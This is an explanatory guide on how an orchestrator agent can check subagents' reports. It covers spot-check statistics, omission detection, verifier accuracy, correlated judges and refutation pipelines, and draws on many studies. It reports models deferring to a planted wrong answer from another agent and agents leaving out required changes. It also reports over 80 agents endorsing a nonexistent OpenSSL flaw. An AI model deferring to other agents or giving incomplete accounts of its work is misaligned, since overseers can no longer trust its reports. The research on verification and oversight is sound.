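Liu tested the envelope on Claude Opus 5 with 53 factual questions that the model couldn't reliably answer from memory. The prompt included a plausible wrong answer, presented as another agent's conclusion. In some runs the model could only search the web, while in others it could also open pages and run code. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer, with 212 runs for each combination.

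| Tools available | Without envelope | With envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 54.2% | 49.5% |
| Search, opening pages and running code | 4.2% | 1.4% |

The extra tools made far more difference than the envelope. When the model could only search, the envelope reduced adoption of the wrong answer by less than 5 percentage points and didn't improve accuracy, which was about 34% with or without it. Adoption fell to 31.6% when the model had to commit to its own answer before seeing the wrong one, although differences in prompt length and wording may explain part of that drop.

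With web search only, a correct answer from the other agent raised the model's accuracy from 32.5% to 99.5%. Liu didn't test the envelope on correct answers, so it might also lead the model to reject some of them.

Liu calls all these results exploratory because the model exceeded its limit on tool calls in 15.5% of runs, so the experiment failed a check set in advance. With web search only, the envelope's effect was statistically significant across all 53 questions but not in a planned analysis of 26 of them. The questions were also unusually hard to look up (the first page of search results didn't name the answer), so adoption rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. Even so, the gap between the two sets of tools is large enough to matter for the refund record. An orchestrator should be able to open the saved test output and rerun the command, because a status field may do little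 for a model that can't check the claim itself.

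## What does a passed spot-check show?

A record can show that someone checked a claim and what they found. But an orchestrator that has checked only 5 of a report's 40 claims still has to decide what to believe about the other 35. Inspectors of factory goods and livestock face the same problem, and the arithmetic they use also applies to reports.

### The chance of missing every error

The charity's report on accounting packages had 40 claims, 2 of them false. If the orchestrator picks 5 claims at random and correctly judges each against its primary source, it will miss both errors 76% of the time, because 501,942 of the 658,008 possible sets of 5 contain only true claims.

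For a report with *n* claims, *f* of them false, the chance that a random check of *b* claims misses every false one is

C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*. Multiplying the chances one pick at a time gives the same answer. The first claim is true with probability 38/40, the next with probability 37/39, and so on down to 34/36 for the fifth.

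Five checks find exactly one of the two errors 22% of the time and both about 1% of the time. An orchestrator that finds an error, corrects it and passes on the rest will therefore nearly always pass on the other error. A failed spot-check is a reason to check the remaining claims.

### From a pass to confidence in the report

The predictive value of a pass is the probability that a report has no false claims, given that its spot-check found none. It depends on the miss rate and on the probability, before the check, that the report had no false claims.

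Suppose an orchestrator receives 1,000 reports of 40 claims each. Half of the reports are entirely true, and half contain two false claims. The orchestrator checks five random claims in each report. All 500 true reports pass, and so do about 381 of the faulty ones. Of the 881 reports that pass, 500 are free of errors, so a pass raises the orchestrator's confidence that a report is entirely true from 50% to 57%.

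Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *p* is the probability that the report was free of errors beforehand and *q* is the miss probability, the predictive value of a pass is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

The table applies it to the same 40-claim reports, again with even odds beforehand.

| Claims checked | Chance of missing both errors | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 51% |
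| 5 | 76% | 57% |
| 8 | 64% | 61% |
| 10 | 56% | 64% |
| 20 | 24% | 80% |
| 27 | 10% | 91% |
| 39 | 0% | 100% |

The 8 checks suggested earlier for the charity raise confidence by only 11 points. Reaching 80% confidence takes 20 checks, and 90% takes 27. In the last row, confidence reaches certainty with one claim still unchecked only because the example assumes that a faulty report has exactly two errors, which can't both be in that claim.

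The fewer errors a faulty report contains, the more checks it takes to rule them out. This table shows how many of the 40 claims the orchestrator has to check, depending on how many errors the report contains.

| False claims in a faulty report | For 80% confidence | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 36 | 38 |
| 2 | 20 | 27 | 31 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 17 |

The required sample is a roughly fixed share of the report's claims. If a report is equally likely to contain two false claims or none, a passed spot-check must cover about half of the claims to give 80% confidence that none are false, and about two-thirds to give 90%, whether the report has 40 claims or 400.

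#### Where the starting odds come from

The even odds are an assumption, and changing them can affect the result more than the check does. Codex's investment memos averaged 63 claims each, and 37% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. If every faulty memo had three refuted claims, about the average, five clean checks would raise the probability that a memo had none from 63% to 69%. The real gain would be a little smaller because some faulty memos had only one refuted claim.

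Only 0.9% of GPT-6 Astra's answers to open financial questions contained hallucinations, so an orchestrator could be 99% confident that an answer had none before checking anything. Five clean checks could raise that confidence by less than one percentage point. Knowing which agent wrote a report can therefore be more useful than a few checks, if someone has measured that agent on similar work.

Passing a spot-check multiplies the odds that a report is free of errors by 1/*q*, which is only 1.31 for five checks on the charity's report. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a similar multiplier for repeated checks on a single claim. Each passed check multiplies a running value by one over the highest chance that a false claim would pass it, and the verifier accepts the claim once the value reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 20, the verifier accepts a false claim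 at most 5% of the time.

If a false claim would pass each check at most half the time, regardless of earlier results, five passes give a value of 32. Five checks aimed at one claim can provide far stronger evidence about that claim than five random checks can about a whole report, because most of the random checks never touch a false claim.

### Longer reports pass more often and prove less

Bańka and Chudziak (2026) gave the formula for the predictive value of a pass in *More Claims, Less Evidence*. They also calculated how this value changes as a report grows, and tested the predictions on artificial reports.

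Bańka and Chudziak built the reports from FEVEROUS, a collection of factual claims that people had labelled according to whether text and tables supported them. A reliable report contained only supported claims, while an unreliable one also contained one, two or five claims that the evidence refuted or didn't settle. The reports had 10, 20, 40 or 80 claims, and the audits checked 3, 5 or 10 of them at random. For each combination, they made 1,000 reports of each kind and audited each report 20 times, with even odds that a report was reliable. The table shows the results for audits of five claims.

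| Report | Unreliable reports that passed | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, 2 false or unsupported | 22.0% | 82.0% |
| 80 claims, 2 false or unsupported | 88.0% | 53.2% |
| 10 claims, 5 false or unsupported | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 80 claims, 5 false or unsupported | 72.0% | 58.1% |

When flawed reports contained two bad claims each, the share of all reports that passed rose from 61% to 94% as the reports grew from 10 to 80 claims. The pass rate rose because the audit covered half of the claims in the shorter reports but only about 6% in the longer ones. A developer who watched only the pass rate would wrongly think that the reports had improved. A longer report that passed was only slightly more likely than not to be free of bad claims. A second set of claims, FEVER, gave almost identical figures.

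When unreliable reports had five bad claims out of 80, raising the number of checks from 3 to 10 reduced the share of them that passed from 81.9% to only 50.0%. The share of passing reports that were reliable rose from 55.0% to 66.7%.

Bańka and Chudziak used the existing labels as a perfect verifier and drew every sample at random, so the results of these experiments had to match the formula apart from chance variation. The experiments are a useful check on the arithmetic, but they don't show whether the formula holds for reports written by agents, which Bańka and Chudziak leave for future work.

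The steep decline also depends on the number of bad claims staying the same as the report grows. When a fifth of the claims were bad at every length, the predictive value of a pass fell only from 81.9% to 76.1%. Real reports probably fall between these two cases. An agent that makes more claims will usually make more mistakes, but it can also surround a few difficult claims with easy ones, such as definitions and company histories.

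Longer reports are also less likely to be free of errors, although the experiments kept the odds even at every length. Suppose each claim is false with probability 1.5%, independently of the others. Then 86% of reports with 10 claims are entirely true, but only 30% of reports with 80 claims. Five clean checks raise these figures to 93% and 32%. When errors are independent and their rate is known, checking one claim gives no information about the others, so the five checks help only by leaving five fewer claims in doubt.

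Bańka and Chudziak recommend checking more claims as reports get longer, or limiting report length. An orchestrator can get a similar benefit by spot-checking only the claims it will use. If it needs only 10 of the charity's 40 claims and both errors are among them, five random checks of those 10 find at least one error 78% of the time, compared with 24% for five checks across all 40.

A pass justifies accepting a report if the predictive value of the pass is at least *L* / (*V* + *L*), where *V* is the gain from accepting a sound report and *L* is the loss from accepting a faulty one. If a faulty report would do four times as much harm as a sound one would do good, the threshold is 80%, which takes 20 checks for the charity. If it would do nine times as much, the threshold is 90%, which takes 27 checks.

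### Weaker verifiers and unequal claims

The calculations so far assume that the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it catches a false claim 80% of the time when it checks one. Five random checks on the charity's report include no false claim 76.3% of the time, one of them 22.4% of the time and both 1.3% of the time. A false claim in the sample slips through with probability 0.2, and two slip through with probability 0.04. The total chance of missing both errors is

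0.763 + 0.224 × 0.2 + 0.013 × 0.04 = 0.808

or 81%. A pass now raises confidence from 50% to 55%. Reaching 80% takes 25 checks instead of 20, and reaching 90% takes 34 instead of 27. Even a check of all 40 claims would miss both errors 4% of the time.

Animal health inspectors use this extension of the formula because a test can miss an infected animal. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies it to a shipment of 100 salamanders, 3 of them infected. The full version also allows for tests that wrongly flag healthy animals. Similarly, if a verifier sometimes rejects true claims, a report with no errors can fail.

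Sampling must also be random. If the orchestrator checks the first five claims, or the five with the most convenient links, the formula no longer applies. A program can draw the sample by numbering the claims and picking numbers at random. Checking the riskiest claims can find more errors than a random sample, but the result doesn't support the same inference about the unchecked claims.

The errors don't have to be scattered at random, because a random sample is as likely to miss two false prices from the same outdated page as two unrelated errors. Shared causes matter because they affect how many errors a faulty report contains. If an outdated page produces five false claims in a 40-claim report instead of one, five random checks find at least one error 51% of the time instead of 12.5%.

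The formula also treats all claims as equally important. A random sample of five has only a one-in-eight chance of including the false price on which the charity's decision depends.

### An error-free report and a low error rate

An orchestrator about to act on one report needs to know that the report contains no false claims. A developer deciding how much checking an agent needs can often use a different conclusion, that the agent rarely makes false claims, which requires different evidence.

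Proving that a report has no false claims is like proving that a herd has no infected animals. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Anything less leaves uncertainty that the inspectors have to quantify. A report is easier in one respect, because a verifier can usually check all 40 claims, but no verifier is perfect either.

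An error rate is a property of the process that produces the reports. If a fraction *r* of an agent's claims are false, the chance that *b* independently sampled claims all turn out to be true is (1 − *r*)^*b*. The highest rate at which a clean result would still occur at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/*b*)

which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

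| Checks, all clean | Highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Five clean checks therefore don't rule out an agent that gets nearly half of its claims wrong. The last row comes from *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which uses it to illustrate what a company would need before letting software process amounts and account numbers without review. For samples of about 30 or more, dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives nearly the same limit.

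The 45% is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in decisions to be cautious can backfire. An orchestrator that assumed a 45% error rate would expect 18 false claims in the charity's report and might discard the whole report.

Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the sample with everything already known about the error rate. If the orchestrator assumes beforehand that all error rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely, its estimate after five clean checks is 14%. Another common assumption meant to be neutral gives 8%. If it starts from 1.5%, in line with the finance audits, and gives that as much weight as 100 earlier checks, its estimate is 1.4%. With so few checks, the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

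### Pooling checks across reports

A developer can learn more from small samples by pooling them across an agent's reports. If an agent submits 12 reports and each passes five checks, the agent has passed 60 checks, enough to put its error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. After 60 such reports, the limit falls to 1%, and each report still needs only five checks.

Even that result doesn't show that the next report is free of false claims. If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, a report with 40 claims still has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, the developer would need about 2,340 clean checks. A pool is better used to set the starting odds for the next report, which the developer can then update using the predictive value of a pass.

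The pool has to include every random check, whether or not it found an error. With about 200 checks, a developer can usually estimate an error rate below 10% to within 5 percentage points. That figure comes from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), which calculates how many records of agents' test runs a reviewer has to read to judge the quality of a test.

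They also allowed for reviewers who overlook problems. To conclude that fewer than 5% of runs are flawed, a reviewer who never misses a flaw must review 59 runs without finding one. A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws needs about 75 such runs, and one who catches half needs about 119. These numbers assume that someone verifies each suspected flaw, so false alarms don't count.

#### A pool of medical claims

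In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from European treatment guidelines. Across all runs, it accepted 14,274 claims. To estimate how many were wrong, a doctor reviewed 100 of them without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors.

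The doctor found five errors in 100 claims, but that 5% rate is too high an estimate because the sample included a disproportionate number of disputed claims. Another model had already disputed 11 of a group of 300 accepted claims. The doctor reviewed all 11 of these but only 89 of the other 289, and found three errors in the disputed claims and two in the rest. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 brings the estimate down to 3.2%, or about 452 wrong claims among the 14,274. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, or 95 to 963 wrong claims. A hundred checks are enough to show that the rate is fairly low, but not to distinguish a 1% rate from a 6% rate.

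Two of the five errors were the same mistake in different answers, a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Masimov and colleagues also checked each initial answer under four search settings, so many of the 14,274 claims are repeats. A hundred claims with repeated errors contain less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the interval. The same problem arises when an orchestrator pools 12 reports that all rely on one web page.

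#### When the pool stops applying

Pooled spot-check results apply to the agent, tasks and conditions that produced them. Mohl and colleagues limit their conclusion about clean runs to the combination of test and model. If a developer replaces the subagent's model, the old checks measure an agent that no longer does the work. Changing only the harness can also make the old checks less relevant, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's hallucination rate varied widely between harnesses in the audit by Zhou and colleagues.

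A new type of task has the same effect, since three hundred clean checks on function names give little evidence about the accuracy of an agent's claims about prices. The verifier can also become less reliable on unfamiliar material. Mohl and colleagues developed a GPT-5.4 reviewer to look for leaked answers in test runs. When they used it on simulated customer service calls, it wrongly flagged customers' ordinary replies as leaks.

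A developer can manage this by storing the model version, harness, task type and verifier with every check, and pooling only the checks that match the current case. After a change, the old results are still a reasonable first guess, but the developer should give them less weight and check more claims until the new pool has grown.

Dividing the pool by type of claim leaves fewer checks for each type and makes it more likely that at least one limit is wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that separate 95% limits for many types of error don't give 95% confidence that all the limits hold. A simple remedy is to split the permitted 5% risk between the types. With ten types, each needs 99.5% confidence, so showing that a type's error rate is below 5% takes 104 clean checks instead of 59.

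### Opening one or two files

The guide *Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did* recommends opening one or two cited files, and the same formula shows how much protection this gives an orchestrator. Suppose a report describes 17 places in a program, each in a different file, and two of the descriptions are false. Opening one file at random finds an error 12% of the time, and opening two finds at least one error 23% of the time. If the report was equally likely beforehand to have no false descriptions or two, two clean checks raise confidence that it has none to 56%. Reaching 80% would take nine clean checks, and reaching 90% would take eleven.

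The rule works much better against reports that are mostly wrong. If nine of the 17 descriptions are false, opening two files finds an error 79% of the time, and if the subagent invented everything, opening one is enough. Two quick checks are a sensible way to catch a subagent that searched the wrong project or never opened the files. They are unlikely to catch an isolated mistake, and the finance audits suggest that isolated mistakes are far more common than wholly invented reports.

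### What a report leaves out

Checking more of a report's stated claims doesn't reveal what the report omits. In the guide's example, a subagent reports that all 17 calls to an old function are easy to change, but the orchestrator's search finds 23 lines with the function's name. If all 23 are real calls, the subagent missed six, and checking each of the 17 it reported would not reveal them.

The orchestrator could then open all 17 listed places and find each one exactly as described. A sample of any size would pass, because the six missing calls aren't on the list being sampled. Checking the listed places can't confirm the false claim that they are all the calls. If the orchestrator changes the 17 and deletes the old function, the other six calls will break.

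The orchestrator can find the missing lines by sampling in the other direction, picking lines from its own search and looking for each one in the subagent's report. With six of 23 missing, checking two lines reveals an omission 46% of the time, and checking five does so 82% of the time. Comparing the two complete lists would be even easier here. Reverse sampling is more useful when the source is long, such as a contract or a meeting transcript.

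#### How common omissions are

Incomplete changes are a frequent failure in programming. In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 170 tasks that required restructuring code in several files without changing its behavior. The best model completed 41.2% of them. Failed attempts consistently changed fewer files than the task needed, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that agents often fail to update every affected file.

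*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old business application to newer software. The agent failed to carry over 100 of the 331 instructions that the researchers evaluated. It wrote wrong or incomplete versions of only six of these, and it ignored most of the rest, even though they were in the material it received. Someone who checked only the code the agent had written could have found the six faulty versions but would have had no reason to notice most of the other failures.

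Three published audits of AI tools that write notes from medical consultations found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite these audits in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* as their reason for testing whether a language model can detect what a note leaves out.

#### Asking a model what is missing

A verifier may miss omissions even when an orchestrator gives it the source and the report and asks whether anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that the models of the time struggled to identify what had been removed from a text when they had the original and the shortened version side by side. They were much better at spotting insertions.

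Fox and colleagues made pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. In some pairs, the faulty note left out a fact from the consultation. In others, a fact was added or altered. Eight differently designed model reviewers then scored the notes. They gave the faulty note a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically optimising the prompt didn't make the reviewers usable for detecting omissions.

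Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, which is reverse sampling applied to every item. A missing fact leaves nothing in the note to examine, but with a list drawn from the source, the model has specific facts to look for.

One prompt that followed this procedure detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A version that checked each fact in a separate step detected 24.6%, wrongly flagged 2.7%, and named the missing fact. Both missed most omissions, especially when another part of the note repeated the missing fact, although a reader might consider these omissions less serious.

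People may be less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Their own tests covered only medical notes. A list of function calls is easier to compare because a program can match the entries exactly.

The method depends on someone being able to list every item in the source. No single document names every accounting package the charity might consider, so neither the orchestrator nor a verifier can sample from the complete set. The subagent can still report which directories it searched, with what terms and on what date. The orchestrator can repeat one of those searches and see whether it turns up a suitable package missing from the report.

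## Which claims should be checked first, and against what?

Random checks are the right way to estimate how many claims are false. But when an orchestrator has time for only five checks, the goal is usually to prevent a bad decision, and for that some claims are much more important to check than others.

The value of a check is roughly the chance that the claim is false, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the harm avoided. Suppose the reported price of the charity's recommended accounting package has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost the charity $2,000. A reported release date has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $20. If a check catches 80% of errors, it is worth $32 for the price and $1.60 for the date. The orchestrator should check the price first, even though the date is five times as likely to be wrong.

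Orchestrators rarely know these numbers, so they need simpler rules for choosing.

| Selection rule | Checks first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any claim, with equal probability | Spends most checks on true or unimportant claims |
| Stakes | Claims whose falsehood would do the most harm | Ignores how likely an error is |
| Dependence | Claims that support the most later work | Needs a record of what relies on what |
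| Stated confidence | Claims the subagent seems unsure about | Misses confident errors |
| Disagreement | Claims on which agents differ | Misses errors that agents share |

### Stakes and dependence

An orchestrator can often judge the stakes of a claim by asking whether its decision would change if the claim were false. A claim also matters more when other claims depend on it. For example, "All the listed prices include tax" may seem minor, but every price comparison in the report relies on it. Checking early also prevents wasted work, and Mao and colleagues found that corrections helped far more before the first action than after it.

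Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, tested a system that chooses each check based on which conclusions it could still help justify. Before any checking starts, a person or a model writes down which combinations of evidence would support each conclusion. For example, a company might accept a security report that has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and a reviewed advisory. If the review is missing, checking the severity rating can no longer lead to acceptance, so the system directs the agent to check the link. A separate program records the results and rejects any conclusion they don't justify.

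On 480 tasks based on public records, an agent that could see the requirements and its own results still reported unsupported conclusions 26.7% of the time. Adding the program reduced this to zero, but that result was guaranteed because the program's rules were also the scoring standard. When the program only refused unsupported conclusions, the agent scored 30.1 out of 100 for justified conclusions, since it often stopped too early. Telling the agent what to check next raised the score to 45.5, and having the program run the remaining checks raised it to 59.2, the maximum possible on these tasks.

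### Stated confidence

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. More confident answers were generally more accurate, but the stated probabilities were often far too high. On 1,000 questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6 points for the worst model. An orchestrator that checks only the claims that a subagent is unsure of will therefore miss many errors.

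Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. HASSUM, a system that Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026) describe in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, does this for every answer a worker agent gives. It draws four more answers to the same prompt and calculates two scores. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes

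−Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0 if all five agree and 1.61 if all five differ. Semantic density measures how closely the answers resemble one another, and it falls when they are vague. If entropy is above 1.1 or density is below 0.8, the orchestrator usually asks again, tries another worker or consults several. The entropy limit is quite loose, because five answers that split two, two and one between three meanings score 1.05 and pass.

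| Test | Accuracy without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 70% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19% | 41% |
| JailbreakBench (refusing harmful requests) | 25% | 61% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR (long deductions) | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro Law | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue (combining several facts) | 55% | 45% |
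| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 68% | 54% |

The scores helped most when workers gave vague or unstable answers. On the two tests that required combining facts from several places, asking again fixed few errors and overturned many correct answers.

Consistent errors were harder to catch. In one run that used entropy alone, a worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder of the University of Pittsburgh. The reply's entropy stayed below the limit, and the orchestrator built its final answer on the mistake. In a run that used density alone, the same mistake triggered a second question, but the worker repeated it in a reply that scored just above the limit. Looking up the university's history would have exposed the error both times, so it is better to check a doubtful claim against a source than to ask the same worker again.

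The workers were mostly small models, and Knowlton and colleagues ran most configurations only once. When they used GPT-5.4 instead, average entropy dropped from 0.949 to 0.058, so there was rarely any disagreement to act on. The system was no more accurate than with the small workers. Comparing repeated answers may therefore be of little use for finding errors in today's strongest models.

### Close votes and shared failures

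An orchestrator can also put the same question to several agents and check the cases where they disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when this works. In their model, nine workers each vote yes or no, and the majority decides. Normally, each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases there is a shared failure, in which several agents make the same error because they used the same faulty evidence. Each worker is then wrong 80% of the time in a milder version and 90% in a more severe one. A check replaces the majority's verdict with that of a verifier who is wrong 2% of the time.

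The close-vote rule checks every 5–4 and 6–3 split, about a quarter of all cases. The table compares it with other ways of using the same number of checks.

| Rule | Wrong verdicts, milder shared failures | Wrong verdicts, severe shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random checks | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Close votes first | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Highest expected benefit first | 7.93% | 6.73% |

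Checking close votes worked better than checking at random when shared failures were milder, but worse when they were severe. The model's formulas show why by giving the probability that the majority is wrong for each vote split.

| Vote | Majority wrong, milder shared failures | Majority wrong, severe shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
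| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the severe version, unanimous votes are the least reliable. In ordinary cases, which make up 90% of the total, all nine workers are right 13.4% of the time (0.8⁹), so 12.1% of all cases are unanimous and right. In shared failures, the other 10%, all nine are wrong 38.7% of the time (0.9⁹), so 3.9% of all cases are unanimous and wrong. Nearly a quarter of unanimous verdicts are therefore false. Ranking by expected benefit puts these verdicts first and the 5–4 votes next, while under the rule for close votes most checks go to 6–3 splits, where the majority is usually right.

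These are exact calculations on synthetic votes, with no language model involved. The calculations assume that every check requires the same resources and that workers' errors are independent given whether a shared failure has occurred. They also use set values for the frequency and severity of shared failures, which a developer would have to estimate. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest sampling cases at every vote split and comparing the majority answer with trusted answers. A developer who hasn't done this shouldn't assume that unanimous claims are safe.

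### Agreement from a shared source

If three subagents read the same outdated price list, their agreement shows only that they read it consistently.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured how misleading repeated reports on the same source can be, using more than 20,000 calls to a language model. Agents extracted information from synthetic documents, and a program combined their reports as if they were independent. With one report on one source, the program's uncertainty range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same source, it did so only 26.3% of the time, because each repetition narrowed the range without adding much evidence. The problem disappeared when 16 reports came from 16 separate sources.

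An orchestrator can't reliably tell whether reports share a source by comparing their wording. Bara tested a program that tried to remove duplicates by grouping similar reports. Rewording the reports changed the average number of groups it found by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04. The orchestrator therefore needs records of where each claim came from, such as the links between claims and sources that He and Yu propose.

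Even agents that read separate material can share errors because they have similar training. Researchers estimate the effect with the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

which converts *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, though independent judges would almost never all fail together. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

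Using different models helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to validate product data and found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Together, the 21 were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

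Agents also need to commit to an answer before they see one another's. In *POIROT* (2026), agents tried to identify which component had caused a system to fail. When they read each other's assessments before voting, they became more unanimous in all nine configurations tested. On one of the systems, discussion changed about half of the verdicts from right to wrong and corrected none.

Filtering claims by type of source can be more consistent than putting them to a vote. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared ways to keep false claims out of memory shared by several agents. A rule based on source type rejected 84% to 88% of false claims, whichever model family the agents used, while a majority vote rejected between 0% and 89%.

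### Checking the summary or the source

A verifier that reads only the subagent's summary can find contradictions in it but not facts it leaves out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports the same problem one step earlier, in the text that tools return to agents. A research assistant for a historical archive searched for documents from 1920, and its tool reported "Found 20 document(s)". The archive contained 4,772, but the tool fetched at most 20 and didn't mention the limit.

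Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on gaps in a tool's output, covering searches that stopped early, incomplete lists of results and estimates that looked exact. Three verifier models judged each answer against the output. They accepted the false answers in all 90 judgements when the output left out the limitation, and rejected them in all 90 when the output stated it. Clearer text helped much less when the tool used two confusing sets of identification numbers, reducing the share of false answers that verifiers accepted from 60% to 47%.

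In another test, verifiers judged 46 false answers that agents had written themselves. Jeffries varied the question and the evidence. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted the false answers.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers needed the missing facts, and they needed to be asked whether the claim was correct. If an orchestrator sends a verifier a summary and asks whether it supports a claim, the verifier may correctly answer "yes" even though the claim is false. The orchestrator should instead ask whether the claim is correct and give the verifier access to the database, file or price list.

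In the milder version of the nine-vote model, checking every case with a verifier that has the same faulty evidence can slightly increase errors. If the verifier is always wrong during a shared failure, 11.80% of verdicts are wrong, compared with 11.57% with no checks.

A second opinion is more useful when it is based on original material. In part of Khosravi and Huo's experiment, a model judged passages from public records, and 10.1% of the judgements that the system accepted as evidence were wrong. Requiring a second, matching judgement cut this to 2.7%, with a small loss of correct conclusions.

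### How accurate are verifiers?

Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to text questions, producing more than 413,000 judgements across 56 pairings. The verifiers saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, but no outside evidence. Most were fairly accurate overall, but overall accuracy can mislead when most of the answers being checked are correct. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a verifier that accepted all its answers would be right about 80.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, only a little better.

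A more useful test is how well a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones. If it accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *a* of wrong ones, and accepts a share *q* of all answers, the true accuracy of those answers is

(*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

People have to label some answers to estimate *s* and *a*. When *s* and *a* are close, small errors in the estimates change the result a lot, so people have to label many answers before the verifier's verdicts are useful for measuring accuracy.

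Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels than having people check a random sample. The best, GPT-5.5 checking the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, would have needed about 31% fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 checking GPT-5.5 would have needed about four times as many. On the questions with images, no pairing reduced the number of labels needed, and GPT-5.5 accepted 40.2% of wrong answers. These figures are for measuring a model's accuracy, and a verifier that doesn't help with that can still catch some errors in a report. But they are a good reason to measure how many wrong claims a verifier accepts before relying on it, especially when it checks a model as strong as itself.

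### Asking a verifier to refute a claim

Many verifiers agree too readily, so some developers tell them to look for reasons why a claim is false. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used this approach for 31 days to filter suspected defects in software and technical standards. Some agents argued for each candidate, while others tried to disprove it. Several of the opposing agents saw only the claim, not the reasoning behind it, so a persuasive argument couldn't sway them. A model from another family then reviewed the candidates that survived.

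This process eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Agarwal didn't test the parts of the process separately, so it's unclear how much the instruction to refute contributed. In the same campaign, more than 80 agents, including ten dedicated reviewers, endorsed a security flaw in the OpenSSL software that didn't exist. An agent with a fresh context disproved it by compiling the program and running a test. In another case, the reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw, and a person had to overrule them to keep it.

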